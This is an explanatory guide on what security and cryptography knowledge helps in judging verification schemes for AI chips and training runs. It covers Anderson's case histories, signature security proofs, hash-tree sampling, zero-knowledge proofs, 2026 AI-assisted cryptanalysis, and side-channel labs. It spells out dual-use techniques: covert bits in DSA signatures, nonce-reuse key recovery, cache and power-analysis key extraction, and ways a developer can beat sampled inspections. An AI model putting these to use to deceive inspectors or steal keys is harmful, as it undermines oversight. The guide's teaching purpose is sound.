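Arms control is the closest precedent for verification between states, and Anderson describes several of its devices in *Nuclear Command and Control*. To monitor a ban on nuclear tests, engineers designed earthquake sensors to sit in steel tubes at the bottom of concrete-filled holes at each country's test sites. A sensor would probably detect anyone drilling towards it. Each sensor would sign its data, but a country could disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that an official had defected with the signing key. The designers therefore had the sensor create its own key after both sides had sealed it.

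The side that doesn't build the sensors will also suspect hidden functions. One answer is *cut and choose*, in which the builder supplies several devices and the other side picks some to take apart. If one of ten devices is doctored and the inspectors dismantle five, they have a 50% chance of picking it. This is harder to apply to AI chips, because it only works if the inspectors can recognise a back door when they see one.

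A plan from the Carter years shows how much a harmless-looking message can carry. The United States would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union couldn't tell which ones to attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report to Moscow whether it held a missile, without revealing which silo it was in. The report was a single signed bit, yes or no. However, some signatures have room for a hidden message. In the Digital Signature Algorithm, one part of the signature is

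*r* = (*g*<sup>*k*</sup> mod *p*) mod *q*,

where *p*, *q* and *g* are fixed public numbers and the signer chooses a new secret number *k* each time. The result looks random. A dishonest signer can keep trying values of *k* until ten agreed bits of *r* spell out the number of the silo, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Anderson's remedy is a signature method that gives the signer no such choice.

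An AI developer should ask the same question about any device that inspectors want to install near its models. Ten hidden bits per signature are far too few to leak a large model's weights, but the device could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 signatures.

Anderson also warns that several layers of checks can all fail at once. If five people work independently and each misses one error in ten, all five should miss the same error only once in 100,000 times. But in 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto an aircraft and flew them to Louisiana. All five checks meant to prevent this failed, because some people skipped their check and others did only part of it. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification are more varied than these checks, but the staff responsible for one layer might still relax because they trust the other five.

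### Seals, sealed boxes and certificates

Tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips may also depend on seals. In *Security Printing and Seals*, Anderson says that some of the hardest cases are those in which the opponent applies the seal. Seals also have to be checked properly. At a 2006 symposium, Sonia Trujillo tampered with nine of 30 food and drug products by simple methods and asked 71 tamper-detection experts to pick them out, and they did no better than chance. The experts were supposed to spend four seconds on each product, though most took longer, and a laboratory examination of an AI server would be far more thorough. Still, the result is a good reason to ask what kind of inspection a proposal relies on.

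Seals also break by accident. Steam-cleaning a truck's engine often breaks the seal on its speed limiter, so a broken seal isn't enough to convict the driver. An AI developer could offer similar excuses, and a treaty that counted every broken seal as a violation would cause many false accusations.

In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson describes how manufacturers tried to secure the boxes that protect banks' secret keys, and how attackers responded. Early boxes erased their keys when somebody opened the lid, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers then set the electronics in hard epoxy, which attackers could scrape away with a knife. When manufacturers put fine wires in the epoxy, attackers could sandblast it and connect their own wires around the damage. Anderson's group never found a way through the hardware of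 a later IBM model, the 4758, but he and Mike Bond found that a programmer could extract PINs or keys by sending a series of permitted commands to the banking software that most customers ran on it. Reviewers of flexHEG should therefore examine the commands for loading new rules as carefully as the enclosure.

The 4758 had the highest American security rating for such devices, but the rating covered the hardware and not the banking software, where the flaw was. Certification can mean even less when the seller chooses the tester. Under a European scheme, Anderson says, manufacturers looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. The authorities could in theory withdraw a lax laboratory's licence but never did.

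The amount of work behind a certificate also varies. The US Food and Drug Administration spends about half a day of engineering effort on a medical device, and its engineers see only the paperwork. Anderson and his colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses. If a chip company says independent experts have tested its attestation system, a researcher should ask how long the experts had and what they left out.

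### Google's book and a 2023 book club

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, by Heather Adkins and colleagues at Google, is about building and running large computer systems, and can complement Anderson's book. *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* (Khachaturov, 2026) recommends two chapters of each for a lecture on testing, code review and formal verification in a short Cambridge course. Anderson's book is more useful for judging verification claims, because Google's engineers control the machines they are protecting, whereas an inspector has to rely on machines that belong to the party suspected of cheating.

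Jason Clinton, who led a security team for Google's Chrome browser, offered a book club on the Google book in 2023 for people involved in effective altruism. He planned 11 one-hour meetings over 22 weeks, each covering two chapters that would take one to two hours to read, for a total of 22 to 33 hours including the meetings. At Google, Clinton had used the book for the first five months of an 18-month programme that retrained software engineers in security. He called the programme successful but gave no figures. The trainees also practised and sat in on security reviews, so any success doesn't show how much the reading contributed.

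Clinton thought the club was too advanced for new graduates and recommended about three years of engineering experience. When asked which parts a recent graduate would find inaccessible, he said all of them. Most policy researchers would therefore struggle too. People later asked how the first round had gone, but Clinton does not seem to have published an answer.

### What reading leaves out

Clinton's trainees needed practice as well as a book, and most people who want to judge verification claims will too. Readers can't learn from a textbook whether their own analysis of a new proposal is any good. Someone who has read about relayed challenges may see them even in systems that already prevent them, and will only discover the mistake if a specialist reads the analysis.

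How much effort an attack takes is also hard to learn from a book. Anderson says that scraping the epoxy off a security module without damaging the components is "just a matter of patience". A reader can't tell from this whether it takes an afternoon or a month, or how many modules a beginner would ruin first. Both matter a great deal for judging who could break a system and how much time and money they would need.

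The book is also getting old. The third edition came out in 2020, and Anderson has since died. Its tamper-resistance chapter says TEEs might allow computing with encrypted data in the cloud, but it predates the TEE.fail attack on attestation keys. The book is therefore too old to be a reliable source for the cost of attacking a current AI chip. Its general lessons have aged better, and the University of Edinburgh (2026) still used the assurance chapter in a March 2026 lecture.

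A reader can get some practice from the case histories by predicting each failure before reading about it. Anderson makes this easy because he often explains how a system works and then starts a section called "What goes wrong". The reader can stop there and write down who would cheat, how, what it would cost and which records would still be reliable. Someone who expected truck drivers to use hidden electronics would learn that these accounted for under 1% of convictions, and would have missed the swap at Penrith. Anderson did the same exercise professionally when he assessed the digital tachograph before its introduction. He checked his report in 2007 and thought he had mostly been right.

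Some failures are almost impossible to predict from a description. Children in Soweto noticed that one make of prepaid electricity meter jumped to maximum credit when the supply fell from 220 to 180 volts. People soon began throwing steel chains over the power lines to give the whole neighbourhood free electricity, and the manufacturer had to withdraw 100,000 meters. Nobody had thought to require a test at low voltage. A reader can't be expected to foresee such a flaw, but may learn to ask what field testing a device has had.

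The exercise also can't show whether an attack that nobody tried would have worked. A reader who knows that a section called "What goes wrong" is coming will always predict failure. Digital postage meters and the IBM 4758's hardware are therefore particularly good cases to include, because they held up well and a reader who predicts failure will be wrong.

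## How much cryptography is needed, and how is it best practised?

Most of the cheats in Anderson's case histories did not attack the mathematics. The tachograph sensor in its box of electromagnets, for instance, still encrypted its pulses correctly. To recognise such cheating, a researcher has to know what the encryption guaranteed, which takes some knowledge of cryptography but far less than designing a cipher does.

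### Choosing a textbook

The standard texts differ mainly in how much they expect the reader to prove. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (Katz and Lindell, 2025) teaches a strict routine of defining what "secure" means, stating what has to be assumed, and proving that the scheme is secure if the assumption holds. The formal prerequisites are only basic probability and arithmetic with remainders, but anyone who has never read a proof will find the 640 pages slow. A 35-hour university course can cover most of the core. The chapter on hash functions includes hash trees and commitments, and the chapter on signatures includes certificates, all of which come up in verification proposals. The book has no chapter on zero-knowledge proofs, which is a serious gap for technical AI governance.

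*A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2023) fills that gap and is free. Its 23 chapters include one on proving properties in zero knowledge and another on attacks against the underlying assumptions. Although it is a graduate text, a beginner can use it selectively. Each security theorem comes with a "proof idea" that outlines why the scheme is secure, and Boneh and Shoup advise readers to skip the detailed proofs on a first reading. They also warn that cryptography is "highly brittle", because a single mistake in a specification or program can make a secure system completely insecure.

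The older *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, from 1996, is mostly useful for looking up how an algorithm works. It was written as a reference for professional cryptographers, and every chapter is free to download. It predates the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its kind, so it is not a reliable guide to what is safe today. Two of its authors and Bart Preneel are now writing a replacement, *Textbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Preneel, 2025). The draft concentrates on what practitioners use, but they warn that some chapters are incomplete or missing.

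*The Joy of Cryptography* (Rosulek, 2021) is probably an easier start than any of these for someone coming from policy work. It is a free, 286-page undergraduate text on how to prove things secure. The first chapter of a newer version, which MIT Press planned to publish in January 2026, covers how to interpret a security proof and what such proofs can't do, which few technical books discuss so early.

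### A signature as a game

Cryptographers define security as a game between a challenger and an attacker. For digital signatures it goes like this:

1. The challenger creates a private key and a public key, and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses any messages it likes, and the challenger signs them.
3. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the challenger never signed.

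A signature scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of forging a signature. This standard is demanding because a forgery counts even if the message is gibberish and the attacker has learned nothing about the private key.

The simplest way of signing with RSA, a public-key method, fails the test. The signer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The signature on a message *m* is *m*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power *e*, mod *n*, and seeing whether the result is *m*.

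With *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, the signature on 2 is 29 and the signature on 3 is 9. An attacker who has seen both can multiply them to get 261, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 33. 30<sup>3</sup> is 27,000, which leaves a remainder of 6, so 30 is a valid signature on 6. The attacker has forged this signature without using *d*. Real values of *n* have hundreds of digits, but the same attack works on them.

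The usual remedy is to sign a hash of the message, because multiplying two hashes doesn't produce the hash of anything useful. Cryptographers use a *reduction* to show that this works against every attacker, not only against the multiplication trick. They prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that they assume is hard, which here is finding the *x* for which *x*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n* = *y*, given *y* but not *d*.

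Suppose a program can forge signatures. A solver can use this forger on the hard problem by playing the challenger. Whenever the forger requests the hash of a message, the solver picks a random number *s* and answers with *s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n*. It can then sign that message if asked, because *s* is the signature. For one hash request, chosen at random, it answers with *y* instead. If the forger later forges a signature on that message, the forgery is the *x* that the solver needs.

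The solver has to guess correctly which message the forger will attack. In lecture slides, David Pointcheval gives the resulting bound, which in simplified form is

P(forge) ≤ *q*<sub>H</sub> × P(solve),

where *q*<sub>H</sub> is the number of hashes that the forger asks for, and the solver gets slightly more time than the forger. The multiplier matters in practice. If an attacker can compute 2<sup>60</sup> hashes, a designer who wants the chance of forgery to stay below 2<sup>−30</sup>, about one in a billion, needs the chance of solving the hard problem to be below 2<sup>−90</sup>. A company can therefore truthfully call a scheme "provably secure" and still choose keys too short for the proof to guarantee much.

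The proof also treats the hash function as a perfectly random table whose answers the solver can choose. Real hash functions are fixed programs, so this is a further assumption. A reader who has worked through one reduction will know to ask about the hard problem, the size of the multiplier and any idealised parts.

### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that the challenger keeps the private key out of the attacker's reach. With some hardware, an attacker can read the key out of the chip, and security in the game then offers no protection. This risk matters more in verification than in most uses of signatures, because the party suspected of cheating owns the machine that holds the key.

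The definition also doesn't cover whether a message is true or how old it is, so a false count of operations or a replayed attestation report can have a valid signature.

Less obviously, unforgeability doesn't guarantee that a signature is valid under only one public key. With some schemes, an attacker who sees a signed message can construct a new key pair under which that message and signature are also valid. This isn't forgery, because the original signer did sign the message. But if two companies each have to submit signed reports from their own chips, one could present the other's report as its own, with a specially made public key. The inspector can easily prevent this by accepting only public keys registered before the reports existed, or by requiring the signed message to name the key. An inspector who thinks "unforgeable" means "only this chip could be the source" won't see the need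 for either precaution.

### Practising on systems that fail

Exploiting these gaps teaches more than reading about them. Cryptopals is a free collection of programming exercises in eight sets. It starts with simple ciphers and goes on to RSA, signatures and, in the last set, attacks that need some abstract algebra. CryptoHack is a free website with shorter puzzles arranged by subject, and learners enter a flag to confirm each solution. Nearly all the exercises on both sites involve the misuse of a sound algorithm.

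Three kinds of exercise are particularly relevant to verification:

- **Repeated random numbers.** The Digital Signature Algorithm needs a new secret number *k* for every signature. If a device uses the same *k* twice, the two signatures give an attacker two equations with two unknowns, *k* and the private key, and school algebra is enough to solve them. A chip with a poor source of randomness could lose its attestation key this way without anybody opening it.
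- **Timing.** A server compares a secret code with the attacker's guess one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with more correct bytes takes slightly longer to reject, so the attacker can find the code byte by byte. The mathematical game gives the attacker only the answer, never the time it took.
- **Extended messages.** Suppose an inspector authenticates log entries by hashing a secret followed by the entry. With several common hash functions, including SHA-256, the final hash is also the function's internal state. Anyone who knows the hash and the length of the input can carry on from there, add text to the entry and compute a valid hash for the longer version, without learning the secret. The standard construction for this job, HMAC, prevents it.

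CryptoHack is easier to start because the learner can begin in a browser and finds out immediately whether an answer is right. Cryptopals takes more effort because the learner often has to write the vulnerable program as well as the attack, but this is a good way to see how reasonable the mistake looks to the person making it. Someone who can't program should learn basic Python first, since reading other people's solutions teaches very little. Asking an AI model teaches just as little, though models can now solve most exercises of this kind.

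Both sites share a drawback with Anderson's "What goes wrong" sections, which is that the learner knows in advance that there is a flaw. Their exercises also don't cover who could carry out the attack or what could still be trusted afterwards. Learners can fill this gap by writing two sentences after each exercise, one on which rule of the security game the attack got around and one on which earlier records an inspector could still trust. For repeated random numbers, the inspector could still trust any report that arrived before the second signature with the same *k*.

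### Committing to a training log

Verification proposals often combine a commitment with random checks, and a beginner can work through the whole calculation. Suppose a developer divides the log of a training run into segments. Each segment records the model's weights at the start, the data used and the weights at the end. The developer hashes every segment, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is a *hash tree*, and the last hash is its *root*. The developer gives the inspector the root, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, regardless of the log's size.

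Later the inspector asks for a segment. The developer sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, so the inspector can recompute the root. For a log with about a million segments (2<sup>20</sup>), that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the root matches, the segment is the one the developer committed to. To substitute another, the developer would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The inspector then reruns the segment and checks that it ends with the weights in the log.

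If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* independent checks all miss is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of catching the developer is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is about 95%. The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as good for a log of ten million segments as for one of ten thousand. This makes sampling attractive for very large training runs. But the result depends heavily on *f*:

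| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

An inspector who checks a random sample of segments will almost certainly catch a developer who falsifies most of a run, but will probably miss a short burst of training on forbidden data that amounts to one segment in 10,000. An inspector who worries about such bursts should also always check certain segments, such as the last ones.

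The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a false segment, but a careful cheat may keep the mismatch small enough for the inspector to tolerate. If each check recognises a false segment only half the time, *f* is effectively halved, and 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting the cheating when 1% of segments are false.

The segments also have to fit together. Otherwise the developer could join genuine segments from two different runs, and every rerun would succeed. To rule this out, the inspector takes a hash of the weights at the start and end of every segment and checks that each end hash matches the next segment's start hash. For a million segments, the hashes take up only 64 megabytes.

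The inspector must also choose the sample after receiving the root, using random numbers that the developer can't predict. Some designs save a round of messages by calculating the sample from the root. The developer can then keep changing an unimportant byte in the log, which gives a new root and a new sample, until the sample misses the false segments. With a 5% chance of escape each time, this takes about 20 attempts on average. Such a design needs about 5,500 checks, which cut the chance of escape on each attempt to about 2<sup>−80</sup>. Someone who remembers only that "300 samples give 95%" could easily approve this design with only 300 checks.

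Checking the log cannot reveal work that the developer never logged. Suppose a company trains one model on 6,000 chips and logs that run truthfully, while another 4,000 chips train a secret model. Every segment in the log is true, so *f* is zero and the chance of detection is zero, even if the inspector reruns the entire log. The 95% applies only to what is in the log, so the inspector needs outside evidence to find out whether the log is complete.

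A learner can write a simulation of all this in an afternoon that builds a small tree, falsifies some segments, draws samples and counts the detections. A useful next step is to play the developer and try to beat the inspector, first when the sample is chosen honestly and then when it is calculated from the root.

### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

Rerunning a segment means showing somebody the weights and data, which a zero-knowledge proof is meant to avoid. Claus Schnorr's protocol demonstrates the basic idea in three messages. Everyone knows the numbers *p*, *g* and *h*, and the developer wants to prove that it knows a secret *x* for which *h* = *g*<sup>*x*</sup> mod *p*.

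1. The developer picks a random number *r* and sends *a* = *g*<sup>*r*</sup> mod *p*.
2. The inspector replies with a random number *c*.
3. The developer sends *z* = *r* + *cx*.

The inspector accepts if *g*<sup>*z*</sup> = *a* × *h*<sup>*c*</sup> mod *p*. (The actual protocol also reduces *z* to a remainder so that its size gives nothing away.)

This is convincing because anyone who could answer two different challenges, *c* and *c*′, for the same *a* could subtract one answer from the other and divide by *c* − *c*′ to get *x*. Somebody who doesn't know *x* can therefore prepare for only one value of *c*, and has to hope that the inspector picks it. Yet the inspector learns nothing about *x*. Anyone can produce messages that look just like these by choosing *c* and *z* first and then working out the *a* that fits, so a record of the conversation can't contain the secret. (This simple argument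 assumes that the inspector really does pick *c* at random.)

An attacker can use the same subtraction to recover *x* from a device that uses the same random number *r* in two conversations. Someone who has done the exercise on repeated *k* already understands half of why the proof works. Boneh and Shoup make a similar connection by devoting a chapter to signatures built from protocols of this type.

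To prove something about AI training, the developer turns the whole computation into a very large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all. For example, it could prove that it knows some data and starting weights that match published hashes, and that the agreed training program turns them into final weights that match another given hash. If the proof system is sound, the inspector can be confident of exactly this claim.

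The inspector can't conclude that the data are real. The developer could have committed to a harmless dataset prepared for the inspection, run the agreed program on it, and used a different model for its customers, and the equations would all still hold. A proof can include a check that the data were signed, perhaps by the dataset's supplier or by a chip that recorded them. But the inspector then has to trust the supplier or the chip, and must again ask who could get hold of the key.

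Starting weights cause a similar problem for limits on computation. A proof that a model came from 1,000 training steps does little to show that it stayed within the limit if the starting weights came from a large secret run. The rule would have to require starting weights that contain no earlier training, such as those generated from a random number that the inspector supplies. Even then, the proof would cover only that model.

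The other obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. The thousandfold overhead that Xia and colleagues give is for light fine-tuning. At three minutes a step, the middle of their range, one chip would take about ten days to prove a fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps, which some developers might accept. If the same ratio held for full training of a frontier model, proving a run that used 10,000 chips for a month would take those chips more than 80 years. The ratio may be quite different for full training, but it would have to be far lower for such proofs to be practical.

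Sampling can reduce the computation that proofs require. Suppose the log has 100,000 segments and the developer proves only the 300 that the inspector picks. At a thousandfold overhead, the proofs take three times as much computation as the original training, while rerunning the same segments takes 0.3% as much. Proofs are most attractive where secrecy matters a lot and the computation is small, such as a safety test or a short fine-tuning run. For large training runs, rerunning samples on a machine that both sides trust looks much more practical, although building such a machine brings back the hardware problems.

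### When the assumptions change

A reduction stays valid, but the problem it relies on may turn out to be easier than people thought. This happened several times in 2026, and AI models did much of the research.

HAWK was a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says an international team including Leiden's Léo Ducas designed it. HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one non-specialist researcher, then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

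HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible until the model did it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover the private key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. At a billion operations a second, recovery would take under five minutes instead of nearly 600 years. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

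Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the break did no practical damage, and public review worked as intended. But a governance researcher who read in early 2026 that HAWK had withstood two years of scrutiny would have had no reason to doubt it. Two years of scrutiny is now weaker evidence that a scheme is secure.

Anthropic announced a second attack at the same time, on a version of AES with seven of its usual ten rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks of its kind but completely impractical, because the attacker would need the encryption of 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages. It was also harder to check than the HAWK attack, which the researchers could run and watch recover a key. Two of them took nearly a month to become confident in the AES result. A non-specialist can usefully ask whether anybody has run an announced attack from start to finish.

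In November Anthropic released quantum algorithms for problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new American standards for resisting quantum computers. Some companies have begun to use ML-DSA, a signature scheme, to sign software and certificates. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) told people already using the standards to do nothing for now. The result is *asymptotic*, meaning it describes how the difficulty grows as one dimension of the problem becomes extremely large, whereas the standards use fixed, fairly small values. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible.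 CIRG expects improvements, but whether these will ever threaten the real standards is an open question.

The most serious and least detailed announcement came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November lattice results. They are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, and are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government has said which algorithms are affected, or whether the flaws weaken them or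 break them completely.

The choice of algorithm therefore matters in practice for verification. If a chip signs its attestation reports with an affected algorithm, someone might eventually forge reports without touching the chip. As with a stolen key, the inspector couldn't tell which stored reports were still good evidence, because the discovery dates are secret. Some zero-knowledge proof systems rely on the same kind of mathematics as older signatures, while others need only a secure hash function. A developer who could break the assumption behind a proof system might "prove" false statements.

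A website can change its cryptographic algorithm with a software update, but chips are harder to change. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An AI chip whose permanent code can check only one kind of signature could have this problem for its whole working life. CIRG recommends systems whose schemes can be replaced quickly, and hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. With a hybrid signature, an inspector accepts a report only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. Whoever can install a better algorithm on a chip may also be able to install a worse one, so a proposal that uses replaceable schemes should state who has that power.

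### A minimum syllabus

Someone who wants to judge verification claims, and not to design cryptography, can get by with this:

| Topic | What the learner should be able to do | Where to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, commitments and hash trees | Recompute a root from one segment and its neighbouring hashes | Katz and Lindell, chapter 6 |
| Signatures and certificates | Write out the security game and list what it leaves out | Katz and Lindell, chapter 13 |
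| Reductions | Follow one proof and name its assumptions and multiplier | Rosulek, or the proof ideas in Boneh and Shoup |
| Misuse | Recover a key from repeated random numbers, and a secret code from timing | Cryptopals or CryptoHack |
| Sampling | Choose *k* for a given *f*, and cheat when the sample is predictable | A short simulation |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Write down the exact statement proved and find a lie that it permits | Boneh and Shoup, chapters 19 and 20 |
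| Assumptions | Say which hard problem an algorithm relies on and whether known attacks are practical | Boneh and Shoup, chapters 16 and 17, with recent expert assessments |

Learners can postpone much of a normal cryptography course. Historical ciphers, the inner workings of AES and the various ways of encrypting long messages rarely affect whether a verification claim is true. Learners can also skip the arithmetic of elliptic curves, algorithms for factoring large numbers, and computation shared between several parties, unless a proposal depends on them. Katz and Lindell mark their more advanced chapters with a star, and readers can skip all the starred chapters and still follow the rest.

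Learners can skip the mathematics of lattices, although that is harder to justify after 2026. Judging a new attack on lattices takes a specialist's knowledge, which a few weeks of study won't provide. Knowing the difference between an asymptotic result and a practical one is more useful. Learners can also skip most detailed proofs, but the signature reduction is worth working through with pencil and paper until they can explain why the multiplier is there.

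## What does side-channel coursework teach?

The timing exercise on Cryptopals teaches that a program can leak a secret through how long it takes to run. University courses on hardware security also teach students to look for leaks from the processor itself. Under a verification agreement, a chip's owner might use a leak to steal an attestation key, and an inspector might use one, such as a data centre's power use, to check what the chips are doing.

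### The MIT and Texas courses

MIT's *Secure Hardware Design* (2026; courses 6.5950 and 6.5951) is mainly for final-year undergraduates and graduate students. In spring 2026 it had eight labs, in which students wrote attacks that work on real machines, and students had to complete all eight to pass. The labs counted for 80% of the grade in the graduate version and 90% in the undergraduate one, and a new in-class exam counted for 10%. Students need a strong grasp of basic computer architecture and experience with C, a programming language that gives close control over memory. They may use AI tools for the labs. The course is worth 12 units at MIT, or about 12 hours of work a week for a term.

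Much of the material is free. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Secure Hardware Design* (2025) covers the spring 2025 course, and the website for MIT's *Secure Hardware Design* offers six labs:

| Lab | What students do | Difficulty, according to MIT | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website fingerprinting | Work out which website another browser window is loading | Easy | Any modern browser |
| Cache side channels | Steal a secret from another program by timing memory | Hard | Linux server, with some tuning |
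| Spectre | Make the processor leak protected data while it runs ahead on a guess | Medium | Linux server |
| Rowhammer | Flip bits in memory by reading the neighbouring rows very rapidly | Hard | Linux server, with some tuning |
| ASLR bypasses | Find where a program sits in memory, then take it over | Easy | Linux server |
| CPU fuzzing | Feed instructions to a processor design to find bugs and hidden back doors | Medium | Linux server |

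The University of Texas course ECE 382N posts its *Course Schedule, Reading List, and Slides* (2025) online. The course has lectures, some with live demonstrations, as well as student-led discussions of research papers and a term project. The schedule lists no labs, but it includes three lectures on trusted execution environments (TEEs), a discussion of attacks on them, and another on newer designs, including one for graphics chips, which run most AI. Another session covers attacks on graphics chips. MIT's *Lecture Readings* for 2025 lists 14 lectures, only one of which has TEEs in its title.

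Someone who wants to assess claims about TEEs will find more relevant reading in the Texas schedule and more practice in the MIT labs.

### How a cache leaks a secret

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor has used recently. In a blog post about an MIT class project, Cook (2024), in *When Machine Learning Tells the Wrong Story*, compares it to a shelf of popular books by the door of a large library. A processor can read from its nearest cache in a few clock cycles, while main memory takes a couple of hundred. Programs that can't read each other's data still share some of the same shelf, and this makes an attack called Prime+Probe possible:

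1. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own data.
2. The victim runs. Whatever it reads from memory pushes out some of the attacker's data.
3. The attacker reads its data again and times each read. A slow read means that the victim used that part of the cache.

The student times only their own memory reads. These times reveal a secret if the secret determines which memory locations the victim program reads. For example, some AES programs use a table of 256 entries, and the first position they look up is *p* ⊕ *k*, where *p* is a byte of the message, *k* is a byte of the key and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Caches move data in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. If each entry takes up four bytes, a block holds 16 entries, so the student learns which group of 16 the victim used, which gives four of the eight bits of *p* ⊕ *k*. A student who knows *p* can then work out four bits of *k*.

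An attacker who repeats the attack enough times to separate these lookups from later ones can get half of each key byte, or 64 bits of a 128-bit key. A program can avoid this leak by using the AES instructions built into many processors, which don't need a table in memory. Whether AES protects the data therefore depends on how the program implements it.

In the MIT lab, students first measure how long reads take from each level of cache. They then write two programs that send each other messages through the cache, and finally steal a secret from a victim program. MIT's instructions for people running the labs themselves describe this lab as the most challenging of the original five (MIT, 2022). The staff made it easier by giving each student a separate processor core and switching off the prefetcher, which distorts the timings by loading data before a program needs it. For the Spectre lab,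 they switched off Linux's defences.

These conditions are easy but realistic, because the owner of an AI server can also choose which programs share a core and change many of the server's settings. A reader assessing a TEE should therefore ask which settings the attestation report covers, and whether the protection still works when the others are set to whatever most helps an attacker.

### Recovering a key from power use

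The power a chip draws varies slightly with the data it handles. Nagpal's (2024) lecture *Power Analysis Attacks*, given at Graz University of Technology, explains how to use this to recover an AES key. Trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys at a billion a second would take about a trillion times the age of the universe. But some steps of AES depend on only one byte of the key, which has 256 possible values. An attacker who can test each of the 16 bytes separately has only 4,096 values to try.

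The attack has five steps:

1. Choose a step that mixes one key byte with known data. The usual choice is *v* = *S*(*p* ⊕ *k*), where *S* is a fixed substitution table that is part of AES.
2. Record the chip's power use while it encrypts many different messages. Each recording is a *trace*.
3. For each of the 256 possible values of *k*, calculate what *v* would have been for every message.
4. Predict the power use from *v*. A common prediction is that power rises with the number of ones when *v* is written in binary.
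5. Compare the predictions with the traces. The value of *k* whose predictions fit best is probably the right one.

Suppose the message byte is 0. If *k* is 82, the table gives 0, which contains no ones. If *k* is 83, it gives 237, or 11101101 in binary, which contains six ones. The two guesses differ by one bit but lead to very different predictions, so the attacker can tell them apart. The attack works less well on the value before the substitution, because similar keys give similar predictions there.

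"Fits best" means the strongest correlation, which the attacker estimates as

*r* = Σ(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x̄*)(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ȳ*)²).

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the predicted power for message *i*, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the measured power at one moment, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. The attacker doesn't know exactly when the chip performs the chosen step, so a program calculates *r* for every moment in the trace and takes the largest absolute value.

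Relatively few traces may be enough to recover the key from an unprotected chip. In *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018), 20 traces weren't enough to distinguish the right key from the others, and for one key byte the right value didn't rank first. With about 100 traces, the right value was obvious.

Many learners practise this on ChipWhisperer, an open-source training board with a small target chip, a circuit that records the chip's power use, and free Python tutorials. The target signals when it starts encrypting, so the traces line up. With other devices, Nagpal warns, students may have to find the right part of the trace by inspection and trial and error. The board can also inject faults. Its creator, Colin O'Flynn, co-wrote *The Hardware Hacking Handbook* (No Starch Press), whose chapter on power analysis is a gentler introduction than most university lectures. A 2007 textbook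 by Mangard and colleagues covers the full theory, and Georgia Tech still taught from it in autumn 2025 (Mooney, 2025, *Power Analysis Part III*).

### What "noise protects the key" means

A large chip does many things at once, most of them unrelated to the key, so a vendor might reasonably say that the resulting noise hides the key from power analysis. Students learn to quantify that claim by estimating how many power traces an attacker would need to recover the key.

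*Introduction to Side-Channel Analysis* (Standaert, 2016) gives the number of traces needed as proportional to *c*/ρ². Here ρ is the true correlation between the power use and the predictions for the right key, and *c* is a small constant that depends on how reliable the attack has to be and how many key values are possible.

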